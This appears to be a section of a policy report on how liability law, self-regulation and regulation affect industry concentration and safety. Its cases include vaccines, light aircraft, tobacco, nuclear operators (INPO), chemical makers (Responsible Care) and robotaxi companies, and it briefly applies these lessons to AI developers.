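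Lawsuits against vaccine makers fell sharply, but most of the companies that had left the market did not return. The number of makers had already fallen by nine between 1967 and 1980, before the wave of DTP suits, and it kept falling after Congress had removed most of the threat of lawsuits, so the suits cannot be the whole explanation. Vaccines earned little compared with drugs that people take every day, the government bought a large share of childhood doses at a discount, manufacturing standards became more expensive to meet, and drug companies were merging anyway. The suits seem to have sped up concentration in an industry that was already shrinking.

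The act also changed who is held responsible for harm. An injured child is more likely to be compensated than under the old system, but the money comes from a tax that all makers, careful or not, pass on to their customers. Safety now depends more on the FDA, which licenses vaccines and can withdraw them.

### Light aircraft

American factories shipped 17,811 private and business aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986, and Piper filed for bankruptcy in 1991. Manufacturers blamed the courts. The industry's annual spending on claims and legal fees had risen from about $24 million in 1977 to more than $200 million by the mid-1980s.

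Small planes last for decades, and a crash victim's family could sue the manufacturer over any of them. An old company could therefore be liable for tens of thousands of planes still in use, with fewer and fewer new sales over which to spread the cost. A new company had no such fleet. This kind of liability hurts established companies most, though a new company that succeeds will eventually build up the same liability.

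In 1994 Congress barred most suits over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Cessna had promised to restart production if the law passed, and did so. Shipments reached 2,816 in 2000. Cirrus, a young company, gained approval for its first factory-built plane in 1998 and became one of the leading sellers within a few years. The limit on lawsuits appears to have brought Cessna back and allowed at least one serious new competitor to enter the market.

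The law didn't bring back the old market, which had been six times as large in 1978. Shipments had already dropped to 4,266 by 1982, when liability costs were still well below their peak. A recession, high interest rates, expensive fuel and a large stock of good used planes had caused much of the decline, and the recovery after 1994 coincided with a strong economy. The law more plausibly affected which companies were willing to build planes than how many planes people wanted.

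The limit on lawsuits doesn't seem to have made flying more dangerous. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that an aircraft was about 14 per cent less likely to have an accident once its manufacturer was no longer liable. They attributed most of the change to owners, who flew somewhat less and avoided some of the riskier kinds of flying.

### Cigarettes

The tobacco case comes closer to regulation by lawsuit. Smokers had sued for decades and almost always lost. Then state governments sued to recover what they had spent treating sick smokers, and in November 1998 the four largest cigarette companies settled with 46 states. They agreed to pay at least $206 billion over 25 years and accept limits on advertising. Congress didn't give the FDA authority over cigarettes until 2009, so for a decade the settlement was the main national restraint on how the companies could sell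 cigarettes.

The amount each company pays depends on how many cigarettes it sells that year. This makes the settlement work more like a tax on future smokers than a penalty for past conduct, and the big companies raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack when they signed it. The danger for them was that a company outside the settlement could charge less and take their customers. The terms dealt with this in detail:

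- Smaller companies that joined promptly paid nothing on sales up to their 1998 market share, or 125 per cent of their 1997 share if that was higher. Above that level they had to pay, so the exemption rewarded them for staying small.
- If the companies in the settlement lost more than two percentage points of the market to outsiders because of it, their payments to the states would fall by three per cent for each further point lost.
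- A state could protect its money by passing and enforcing a law that made outsiders put a similar amount per cigarette into a locked account for 25 years, in case anyone won a judgment against them.

All 46 states passed such laws. They now had a financial interest in protecting the market share of the companies they had sued, which fits Stigler's theory of regulation.

The protection was imperfect at first. Outsiders' share of the market grew from less than 1 per cent in 1997 to about 8 per cent in 2003, helped by a loophole in a refund rule that the states then closed. Mergers in 2004 and 2015 reduced the four big companies to two, though these might have happened anyway, since Americans were smoking less every year. State laws kept newcomers at a disadvantage. Without them, a court judgment for the same 206 billion dollars would have burdened the four largest companies and left every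 new competitor free to undercut them.

### Hazardous work that moved to small firms

In 1973 Allied Chemical outsourced its production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees ran from a converted filling station in Virginia. Allied supplied the raw materials and bought the product. Dust covered the floor of the plant and waste went into the James River. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) recounts that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined Life Sciences $3.8 million when the whole company was worth $32. Life Sciences never paid. But Allied had polluted the river too, and a judge fined it more than $13 million, later reduced to $5 million after Allied gave $8 million to an environmental fund.

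In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) asked whether large companies commonly limit their liability by handing dangerous steps in production to smaller ones. They studied hazards such as exposure to carcinogens at work, which causes disease only many years later. By the time workers fall ill, a small company may have closed or paid out everything it earned, so a large company can reduce its own potential losses by having a small one do the dangerous work.

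Ringleb and Wiggins ran a regression on the entry of small firms across the American economy between 1967 and 1980 to test whether more had entered hazardous sectors after liability rules became tougher in the early 1970s. They found a substantial increase associated with the change. Later writers usually cite the study for a rise of about 20 per cent in the number of small corporations. If that is right, tougher liability did the opposite of what the concentration claim predicts.

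But a count of new firms can't show who set them up or why. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) offers another explanation for the same result. In its model, firms of different sizes can enter and leave an industry. If large firms have no cost advantage, only the smallest survive once courts impose liability, because bankruptcy will spare them part of the damages and so they can charge less. Newcomers with few assets can therefore displace large companies even if those companies never spin anything off. The two explanations are compatible, and a later study by Ringleb and two colleagues did find that large firms in hazardous industries had become less likely to do every stage of production themselves.

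The tanker trade shows how openly companies can plan to avoid liability. In 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Congress in effect removed the limits on shippers' liability. Van 't Veld and colleagues report that some oil companies curtailed shipments to America in their own vessels, and that a Texas trader offered to take on the liability by owning refiners' oil while it was at sea, for at least 10 cents a barrel. The share of ocean-going tankers in American trade owned by single-ship companies rose from 29.6 per cent in 1980 to 45.5 per cent in 1991. The law can't explain most of that increase, because most of the period came before it.

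Evidence from toxic spills is more mixed. Under strict liability, a polluter must pay even if it was careful. American states adopted strict liability for contaminated sites at different times; 27 had such laws in 1987 and 40 had them in 1995. Alberini and Austin compared these laws with the spills that companies reported to the EPA over the same nine years, allowing for differences in how much manufacturing and hazardous waste each state had.

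Alberini and Austin found that strict liability was associated with less severe spills, after correcting for the fact that states with serious spills were more likely to adopt it. Without this correction, the laws didn't seem to work. The correction depends on a good model of why states chose these laws, so the result is less secure than one from an experiment would be. Alberini and Austin also found signs that riskier processes had moved to smaller firms.

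A later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* qualifies the earlier finding. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes under strict liability, but "their number has not necessarily grown". Dangerous work can move to small companies that already exist, which a count of new firms would miss. Legal scholars have had a similar dispute about companies in general. Lynn LoPucki argued that businesses were learning to put their liabilities into subsidiaries with few assets, and that this might one day make liability useless. Schwarcz's *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing* reports James J. White's reply that the data showed no increase in such techniques. There is good reason to think that companies sometimes shield their assets in this way, but much less agreement about how often.

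### Self-driving cars

Several pressures acted on the makers of self-driving cars within a few years, and they can be partly separated. Late in 2016 Uber tested its cars in San Francisco without the permit that California required. The state revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona, which had almost no rules for self-driving cars and whose governor welcomed the company. In March 2018 one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators also blamed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk and supervising its drivers.

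The governor suspended Uber's tests in Arizona eight days after the crash. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks for an undisclosed amount, and prosecutors declined to charge the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Neither the lawsuit nor public anger ended the programme, and Uber restarted limited tests in Pittsburgh nine months after the death. In December 2020, Uber handed the self-driving unit to a start-up, Aurora, in a deal that included a 400 million dollar investment in Aurora. By then the pandemic had hit Uber's main business, which was losing billions of dollars a year. The death badly damaged the programme, but a richer owner might have kept it.

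Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, fared worse with a regulator. By the summer of 2023 San Francisco's fire chief was complaining about its cars, and protesters were disabling them by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. California nevertheless let Cruise expand its paid service in August. On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said that the cars were unsafe and that the company had withheld footage of the dragging.

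Two days later, Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide. Its chief executive resigned, and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff. State and federal penalties came to about $2.1 million, and the injured woman reportedly received between $8 million and $12 million. These sums were tiny compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise. The suspension did far more damage because it stopped the service and destroyed the authorities' trust in the company. But Cruise had resumed supervised driving in other cities by the time General Motors stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to catch up in a competitive market.

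Another self-driving company, Argo AI, closed in October 2022, though it had no widely publicized death and had not lost a permit. Its owners, Ford and Volkswagen, had decided that profits were too far away, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. The closure helps show that owners' finances could drive self-driving companies out of business even without pressure from courts, regulators or the public.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, has outlasted all three. In February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, and it raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. Crowds have burned its cars, and in December 2025 it recalled its software after cars had driven past stopped school buses. But it kept its permits, and Alphabet had funded the work since 2009. Its main American rivals, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, also carry passengers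 in the United States, and they have rich owners too.

Of the four pressures, the owners' finances had the most influence on which companies survived. Regulators determined how suddenly Cruise stopped. Victims' lawsuits cost the companies little and ended quickly, and public anger had its largest effect when an official who could suspend a permit had a reason to act. In Cruise's case, the licensing system also gave regulators real control, though only after the first serious injury.

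### When lawsuits concentrate an industry

A company can escape liability most easily when it can separate the dangerous work from its valuable assets. Two people with a filling station could make the pesticide Kepone, and a tanker company can start with one ship. Vaccines need an expensive, licensed plant, and a robotaxi service needs thousands of cars and years of losses before it earns a profit. Companies in those industries therefore have assets that victims can seize, and a firm too small to survive a lawsuit is usually too small to enter. Liability in such industries tends to favour the largest companies, although it was probably not the main reason for their dominance in vaccines and robotaxis.

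Size also matters if it makes accidents easier to prevent. Van ’t Veld and colleagues show that liability is certain to favour large firms if a firm ten times as big has no more accidents in total than a small one, because the larger firm can spread the cost of each accident over ten times as much output. If the larger firm's safety advantage is smaller than this, the outcome depends on how large the accidents are and how much of the damage a small firm could avoid paying for by going bankrupt.

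When a government leaves an industry "to the courts," the details of liability law may determine how concentrated the industry becomes, and legislatures can change the result in either direction. The tobacco laws made newcomers set money aside for lawsuits that nobody had yet won, and a minimum asset requirement would shut out firms with few assets more directly. The aircraft law reduced the burden of old claims, which made it easier for others to compete.

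Concentration also doesn't guarantee that the surviving companies will be careful. Van ’t Veld and colleagues found that a monopolist's extra wealth never fully solves the judgment-proof problem, because the monopolist will either take too little care or charge too much. A company worth $100 billion can pay damages for an accident that costs $1 billion, but if the accident costs $1 trillion, the company is like Shavell's firm with too few assets. The same is true of an AI developer, however many lawsuits it already faces.

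## Self-regulation after disasters: nuclear operators and chemical makers

A company that owns a nuclear reactor could also cause more harm than it can pay for, and an accident at its plant could put other nuclear operators out of business. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water, and about half its core melted. Little radiation escaped, but a presidential commission concluded that obeying the federal rules was not enough. It told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants.

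Chemical companies faced a similar crisis after December 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Their programme, Responsible Care, let each company assess itself. The nuclear and chemical industries both hoped to prevent harsher laws. The evidence that private oversight helped is much stronger for nuclear power, though the federal regulator probably deserves a good part of the credit there.

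### Inspecting one another's reactors

INPO sends teams to each plant about every two years. The teams, which include staff on loan from other companies, examine the equipment, the operators' knowledge, the written procedures and the quality of management. By 2010 they had made more than 1,200 visits, or over 16 per plant. INPO also circulates reports of faults and near-accidents, so that when a valve fails at one company's plant, other companies can fix the same type of valve at theirs.

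INPO has no legal authority over its members, so it relies heavily on embarrassment. Each plant gets a grade from one (the best) to five. Once a year the chief executives meet in private, and INPO's president shows them everyone's grades by name. The standard account, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes a chief executive from Rees's book, who said that executives with top grades "puff up" at the meeting, while those with fours and fives have to sit through a frank discussion of their problems.

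The book's title comes from a speech by Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, who told his fellow executives that each licensee was "a hostage of every other licensee". Taylor and Wolak give two reasons why the operators depended on each other. Other power stations can produce electricity, so after a second accident the public could demand the closure of every reactor in the country. The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, also requires all reactor owners to contribute if the damages from one accident exceed the operator's own insurance.

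At first INPO sent its inspection reports to the whole industry. Rees read dozens of them and noticed how tactful they were. INPO wrote them that way because the chief executives who controlled it were nervous that such reports might hurt them. INPO then began giving each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, who later led INPO, said this made discussions more candid. It also means people who live near a reactor can't find out its grade.

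Rees's best-known example of INPO's influence is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's inspectors found the plant's managers unwilling to enforce standards, and a year later they again found serious problems. INPO sent a stern letter to the owner, Philadelphia Electric, and met privately with its executives, but this didn't resolve the problems. INPO then assembled a panel from the industry, which criticised the senior managers so harshly that the company's board pushed them into early retirement. Their successors made the changes INPO wanted, and the plant improved.

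However, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, had also acted. In March 1987 it ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty, and the company could not restart the plant without the NRC's consent. INPO had warned the managers for years, but they left only after the NRC had closed the plant and the company was losing money on it every day.

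INPO also puts pressure on its members through insurance. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by Congress's auditors, explains that INPO sends its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The utilities sponsor this insurer, which covers damage to their plants and the cost of buying electricity while a reactor is out of service. Ellis lists insurance rates among the ways INPO holds its members accountable. But the insurers that cover harm to the public did not receive the reports, so this pressure reflected the owners' potential losses rather than harm to their neighbours.

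The NRC's inspectors, who work permanently at the plants, have to read INPO's reports but may not keep copies or use them as the basis for regulatory action. INPO can also go to the NRC directly, and had done so twice by the late 1990s. In one case the NRC carried out its own inspection and ordered a shutdown.

The risk of this arrangement is that the regulator will leave too much to the industry. In 1982 the NRC cut its inspections of how well managers ran their plants from ten a year to between three and six, because INPO was doing similar work. In 1991 the auditors found no sign that the agency still used INPO's inspections in place of its own. But in about twelve cases over two years, it had decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry in private, so the public did not get the warning. In 2017, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why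 NRC Nuclear Safety Inspections are Necessary*, the industry proposed replacing the agency's engineering inspections with self-assessments.

Both kinds of inspection can also miss a serious problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The damage had been growing for years while INPO and the NRC were inspecting the plant.

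### The fall in emergency shutdowns

The usual evidence for INPO's success is the fall in emergency shutdowns, or scrams. A reactor scrams automatically when its instruments detect a possible safety problem, and operators can trigger a scram by hand. Unplanned automatic scrams fell by almost 90 per cent between 1980 and 1995, according to industry figures in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996). The NRC counted about 50 in the 2007 fiscal year, or roughly one for every two reactors.

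Progress since then has been slower. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a running count on an industry jobs site, lists 779 scrams from 2011 to partway through 2026. Operators triggered 315 by hand. The other 464 were automatic, or about 30 a year, at somewhat fewer reactors than in 2007. The combined annual total peaked at 69 in 2013.

INPO inspected every American nuclear plant, so there are no uninspected ones to compare them with. Research that Taylor and Wolak cite partly makes up for this. The risk of an unplanned outage was already falling as operators gained experience, but it fell faster after Three Mile Island, and it fell most at the plants that had been worst before. We would expect this pattern if someone was pressing the worst plants to improve, but it doesn't show whether that was INPO.

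The NRC also changed its methods after the accident. Its *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* credits the improvement partly to permanent inspectors, immediate reporting of serious events and publication of data on each plant. Some states began to pay utilities more if their reactors ran for more of the year, which gave the owners a financial reason to prevent scrams. Mergers and competitive electricity markets may have helped later, but they can't explain much of the fall before 1995, because most of the mergers and all of the reactor sales came afterwards.

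There is some separate evidence for the regulator's role. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) reports that reactors with longer operating licence reviews later had fewer reportable safety events, even after allowing for many other differences. The long reviews may have caught faults in the plants, or companies under close scrutiny may have hired better engineers. A correlation can't distinguish between these explanations.

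A scram is a safety system working as intended, so a fall in scrams is only indirect evidence about the risk of a meltdown. The United States has had no accident as serious as Three Mile Island since 1979, which is encouraging, but such accidents are so rare that the country might have avoided another one even without INPO.

### Fewer owners under the same regulator

Ownership of American reactors became much more concentrated in the 1990s and 2000s. At the end of 1991, 101 utilities owned at least part of a nuclear plant. Twenty years later, ten companies owned more than 70 per cent of the industry's capacity. The number of companies operating reactors fell from 45 in 1995 to about 25.

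Much of this followed from changes in how companies sold electricity. Until the late 1990s, states set the prices that utilities could charge, and a utility could usually recover its costs whether its reactor ran well or badly. Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies that had to accept the market price. The other reactors stayed under the old system, and all 103 kept the same safety regulator.

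*Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) compared the monthly output of reactors that changed hands with that of reactors that did not, over 40 years. Deregulation and consolidation were together associated with a 10 per cent increase in operating performance, mainly because reactors spent less time out of service. *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (2019) later replicated the increase in output.

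The financial incentive was large. Electricity typically sold wholesale for about 55 dollars per megawatt-hour, while running a reactor cost about 15. A 1,000-megawatt reactor therefore earned its owner almost a million dollars a day above its running costs, and the owner lost that income whenever the reactor stood idle.

Company size seems to have mattered much less than the new way of earning money. In a preliminary version of their paper, Davis and Wolfram (2011) compared companies that ran different numbers of reactors, and found that consolidation improved performance but explained very little of the total gain. Bigger companies might run reactors better because they can move skilled staff and good procedures between plants. Exelon, the largest owner, sold its methods to other companies as the "Exelon way".

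The worry was that owners would keep reactors running when they should stop for repairs. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this with difference-in-differences, which takes the change in safety at the reactors that were for sale and subtracts the change at the others over the same period. For example, if unsafe events fell by five a year in the first group and by three in the second, the estimated effect of the sale would be a fall of two a year. This removes the effect of anything that improved safety everywhere, such as a new NRC rule or better training from INPO.

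Safety did not worsen at the reactors that changed owners, and it may have improved. Hausman found fewer fires, fewer unplanned changes in power that signalled a malfunction, fewer serious enforcement actions and lower radiation exposure among workers. The estimates are imprecise because unsafe events are rare, but they changed little when she varied the assumptions. Her explanation is that accidents and breakdowns close a plant for a long time, so an owner who wants to sell as much electricity as possible has a reason to prevent them.

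Hausman warned against drawing strong conclusions from this. Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and limited liability gives owners too little reason to prevent one. An owner who expects to close a plant soon may also skip repairs. Above all, her explanation depends on a regulator that can shut an unsafe plant. Without such a regulator, a fault that hadn't yet caused a breakdown might cost the owner nothing.

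Taylor and Wolak were more worried about competitive markets. Prices in Texas reached 3,000 dollars per megawatt-hour in the summer of 2011. At that price a large reactor would take in about 3 million dollars an hour, so its owner might be tempted to put off a shutdown it would have accepted on an ordinary day.

These studies give the concentration claim some support, since a few large companies took over a dangerous technology and safety did not decline. But nobody in this industry may run a reactor without a federal licence. The studies cover concentration combined with heavy regulation, so they provide little evidence of how the same companies would have behaved without that regulation.

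### Chemicals: a code without penalties

American chemical companies were already unpopular before Bhopal. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for the mistakes of careless ones. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, made Responsible Care a condition of membership.

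The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. They covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, transport, products and relations with the public. But the codes specified practices rather than results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes" without setting a target, so a company could comply by redesigning a production line or, in principle, by using less paper in its offices.

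Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody from outside had to check it. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but by the late 1990s it had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for the weak enforcement, because it limits agreements between competitors and often prevents an industry from punishing its own members.

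King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this gentle approach had reduced pollution. They could do so only because Congress, after Bhopal, had required factories to report their toxic chemical releases every year, whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care. They matched these reports to 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and members owned about a third of the plants.

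A pound of one chemical may be thousands of times more dangerous than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted each by its toxicity. Their weights came from the amounts that trigger an emergency response after a spill, which are one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol. A pound of arsenic therefore counted as much as 5,000 pounds of alcohol. For each branch of the industry in each year, they then worked out how much pollution one would expect from a plant of a given size:

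relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size and type

Members of Responsible Care tended to have dirtier plants, relative to similar plants, than non-members did. They also tended to be larger and better known, and were more common in the dirtier branches of the industry. A company with a poor record had a good reason to join, because membership made it look like other companies.

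After 1990 the programme's members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did, although the industry as a whole cut its toxic releases by nearly half over the period. After the programme began, the annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and by less than 2 for members.

King and Lenox found no sign that members of Responsible Care improved faster than other companies. Their evidence that members improved more slowly is weaker, and it does not establish that the programme made them dirtier. The slower improvement on the relative measure was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies. However, that test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their pollution more honestly at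 the start, which would have made them look worse. The study measured routine pollution, whereas Bhopal was an accident, so a company could have made its plants less likely to explode without changing its score.

King and Lenox thought some companies had joined for the sake of their reputation and then made too little effort. A visitor or journalist could see that a company belonged to the programme, but not whether it followed the codes. Non-members lacked the protection of membership, so campaigners may have pressed them harder.

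By 2002 the association had replaced the programme's old codes with a management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders had to verify, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Compliance and auditing became mandatory for members. King says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his research with Lenox with a direct role in the reform. The new audits removed the weakness that the study had exposed, since a company could no longer simply declare that it was complying. But an audit can confirm that a company has a system for managing waste without showing that the company produces less of it, and the data end in 1996, too early to show whether the audits reduced pollution.

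### Why the nuclear scheme worked better

The two schemes differed in several ways at once.

| | Nuclear power (INPO) | Chemicals (Responsible Care in the 1990s) |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 26 companies in 2011 | 130 to 160 companies |
| What one disaster could cost the others | Closure of the whole industry | A worse reputation and stricter laws |
| Who inspected | Teams from outside the company | The company itself |
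| Penalties | Low grades in front of other chief executives, higher insurance rates, pressure on the board | Expulsion, which never happened |
| Role of the regulator | Could read the inspection reports and close a plant | Enforced pollution laws, but not the industry's codes |

Two cases can't show how much each difference mattered, and some of the differences depend on one another. An association with 26 members can inspect them all and gather their chief executives in one room, and each company can see that its own behaviour affects the industry's future. Among 160 companies, it is easier for each to leave the work to others. But a small membership would not have helped much if the members had assessed their own performance.

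A shared reputation was not enough either, because the chemical companies also had one. King and Lenox note that a trade association can protect its members' reputation by changing what people think as well as by reducing pollution, and advertising may be cheaper. They suggest that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", people who can find out how a company is performing and have no stake in sparing it. INPO's inspectors met only part of this condition, since they came from outside the company but worked for the industry, and the NRC supplied the rest.

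Banking shows that a few large firms and a powerful regulator may not be enough to make self-regulation work. Taylor and Wolak compared the nuclear industry with American finance before the 2008 crisis. The New York branch of the Federal Reserve could have objected when Citigroup built up hidden risks in 2006, but did not. The mortgage company Fannie Mae cultivated politicians by finding jobs for their friends and relatives. Banks also had less reason than nuclear operators to police one another, because the public could do without nuclear power but not without banks.

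Nuclear companies had another advantage that is hard to reproduce. When they founded INPO, they sold electricity at regulated prices in separate territories, so they lost little by sharing methods with one another. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission suggested a similar institute for offshore drilling. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* supported the idea but noted as obstacles that oil companies use more varied technology, guard trade secrets and have more reason to fear antitrust cases.

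Like the nuclear companies, AI developers are few and share a reputation. Trout argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry, and proposes that governments require catastrophe insurance in a way that encourages the main developers to form a joint insurer. But the developers compete directly and keep their methods secret, as the oil companies do. The voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 adds outside auditors, though the nuclear record suggests that their findings will matter most if someone can stop a company that ignores them.

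## Does regulation make markets more concentrated? The statistical evidence

Regulation favoured the established airlines and the largest drug companies, but the boiler code left the boiler market open. Individual examples can support almost any view of what regulation usually does, so economists have compared hundreds of industries at once. They disagree about the results, but most start by suspecting that complying with a rule costs a small company nearly as much as a large one.

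### How a fixed cost favours large companies

Suppose a new law makes every company in an industry spend $2 million a year on lawyers, tests and paperwork. For a company that takes in $10 million a year, that is 20 per cent of revenue and probably more than its profit. For a company that takes in $10 billion, it is 0.02 per cent of revenue. If the law instead cost every company 2 per cent of its revenue, the large company would pay $200 million and gain no advantage over the small one.

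Legislators can protect small companies by exempting them. Here is the same law with an exemption for companies whose revenue is below $50 million:

| Annual revenue | Cost without the exemption | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% of revenue | nothing |
| $50 million | 4% | 4% |
| $100 million | 2% | 2% |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

The smallest company is now better off than its larger rivals, but growth has become more expensive. If companies earn 10 per cent of revenue before paying for compliance, one just under the threshold makes about $5 million. Once it crosses the threshold, compliance costs reduce that to $3 million, and it needs $70 million in revenue to make $5 million again. Some companies will choose to stay small, so the exemption protects start-ups but may leave the largest companies with fewer mid-sized challengers.

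### Measuring rules in dollars

Singla's *Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (2023) makes the strongest statistical case that regulation concentrates markets. American agencies have to estimate what their major rules will cost and say whether small firms must comply. Singla found exact annual costs for 400 rules, trained a machine-learning model on them, and used it to extract costs from the text of other major rules. The data cover environmental, workplace and other "social" regulation from 1970 to 2018. By 2018 these rules cost companies almost $1 trillion a year more than in 1970, or about 5 per cent of American national income.

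The average cost was $9,093 per employee at small firms and $5,246 at large ones. This comparison is weaker than it looks. Singla divided the cost of each rule equally among the workplaces it covered, so a workplace with ten employees automatically has a higher cost per head than one with a thousand. Evidence on what happened to companies after costs rose is more useful.

Singla compared small and large workplaces in the same industry, state and year, so that a recession or a fall in demand would affect both groups. When regulatory costs doubled, employment fell by 1.5 per cent at small workplaces and rose by 1.4 per cent at large ones. In a finer breakdown, employment fell at workplaces with fewer than 100 employees, rose at those with more than 1,000, and showed no clear change at those in between. One would expect this pattern if much of the cost is fixed.

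Singla's best-known result is that regulation explains 31 to 37 per cent of the rise in market power. Singla calculates this by multiplying the estimated effect of regulatory costs by the growth in those costs, then dividing by the actual rise in concentration. For example, if an industry's Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) rose by 100 points and the growth in costs predicted a rise of 31, regulation would explain 31 per cent. The figure was 30.8 per cent for the HHI and 36.9 per cent for the markups (prices relative to costs) of the top tenth of firms by sales.

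These percentages rest on the assumption that the rules caused the changes. Two findings support it. Small and large workplaces had not been diverging before big increases in costs, and rules that agencies proposed but never adopted had no effect on concentration. But adopted and abandoned rules may differ in other ways, including which industries they affect. Singla found that large firms, in their comments to agencies, opposed rules that applied only to them about 65 per cent of the time and supported rules that also affected small firms 81 per cent of the time. If such lobbying works, the rules that survive will tend to be in industries where large firms are already strong. The HHI figures also cover only companies listed on the stock market, so they leave out many of the small firms that the theory is about.

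Until the late 1990s, small firms had lower regulatory costs per employee than large firms, partly because agencies exempted them from many rules. After that, small manufacturers paid more than large ones, but small retailers still paid less. Singla also found some signs that regulation was associated with healthier competition in the earlier period. In the later period, it was associated with lower productivity, higher prices and fewer new entrants when an industry offered good opportunities.

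### Counting the word "must"

Most other American studies use RegData, a database from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that generally favours free markets. RegData counts the words "shall", "must", "may not", "prohibited" and "required" in the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains all federal rules in force. Software then estimates how likely each part of the code is to concern each industry. An industry's score for a year is

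sum over all parts of the code of (restrictive words × probability that the part concerns the industry)

A part with 200 restrictive words and a 60 per cent chance of concerning mining would add 120 to mining's score. If it also had a 5 per cent chance of concerning retail, it would add 10 to retail's score.

This is better than counting pages, and the scores look sensible. Waste management scores more than ten times as high as courier services. But a "must" that requires a new label counts as much as one that requires a new factory. An exemption for small firms can leave the count unchanged, or raise it if the exemption comes with conditions. RegData also leaves out state law and does not measure whether rules are enforced. Singla found that a rule's word count did not predict its cost in dollars.

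Bailey and Thomas (2015), in *Regulating Away Competition*, matched RegData to census figures for 215 industries from 1998 to 2011. They tested whether an industry had fewer new firms than usual in years when it had more rules than usual, after adjusting for nationwide changes from year to year. A 10 per cent increase in regulation was associated with 0.5 per cent fewer new firms and 0.9 per cent less hiring. Regulation had no clear effect on how many firms closed, except that slightly fewer large firms did. The published version, Bailey and Thomas (2017), reports that large firms were less likely than small ones to leave a heavily regulated industry.

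They interpret this as evidence that established companies benefit from regulation. But the evidence that small firms suffer more is thin. The estimated fall in new large firms was bigger than the fall in new small ones, though the estimate for large firms was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The overall effect was also small. They estimate that the 24 per cent growth in federal regulation over the period cut the number of new firms by 1.2 per cent, or about 30 a year in an average industry.

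A loss of that size would barely show up in an HHI. If 30 missing firms would each have had 0.01 per cent of the market, and all their customers go to a leader with 30 per cent, the index rises by about 18 points. The damage to competition would be much greater if one of those firms would otherwise have grown into a serious rival, but a count of new firms can't show whether one would have.

Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, used RegData to study the related question of whether regulation had made American business less dynamic, and found no such effect. Fewer companies were starting and fewer workers were changing jobs. New workplaces fell from 13.7 per cent of the total in 1980 to 11.7 per cent just before the 2008 recession. If the growth of regulation were responsible, the decline should have been worst in the industries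 where regulation grew most, but it wasn't across the 75 industries studied from 1999 to 2013. The decline was widespread and also occurred in lightly regulated industries.

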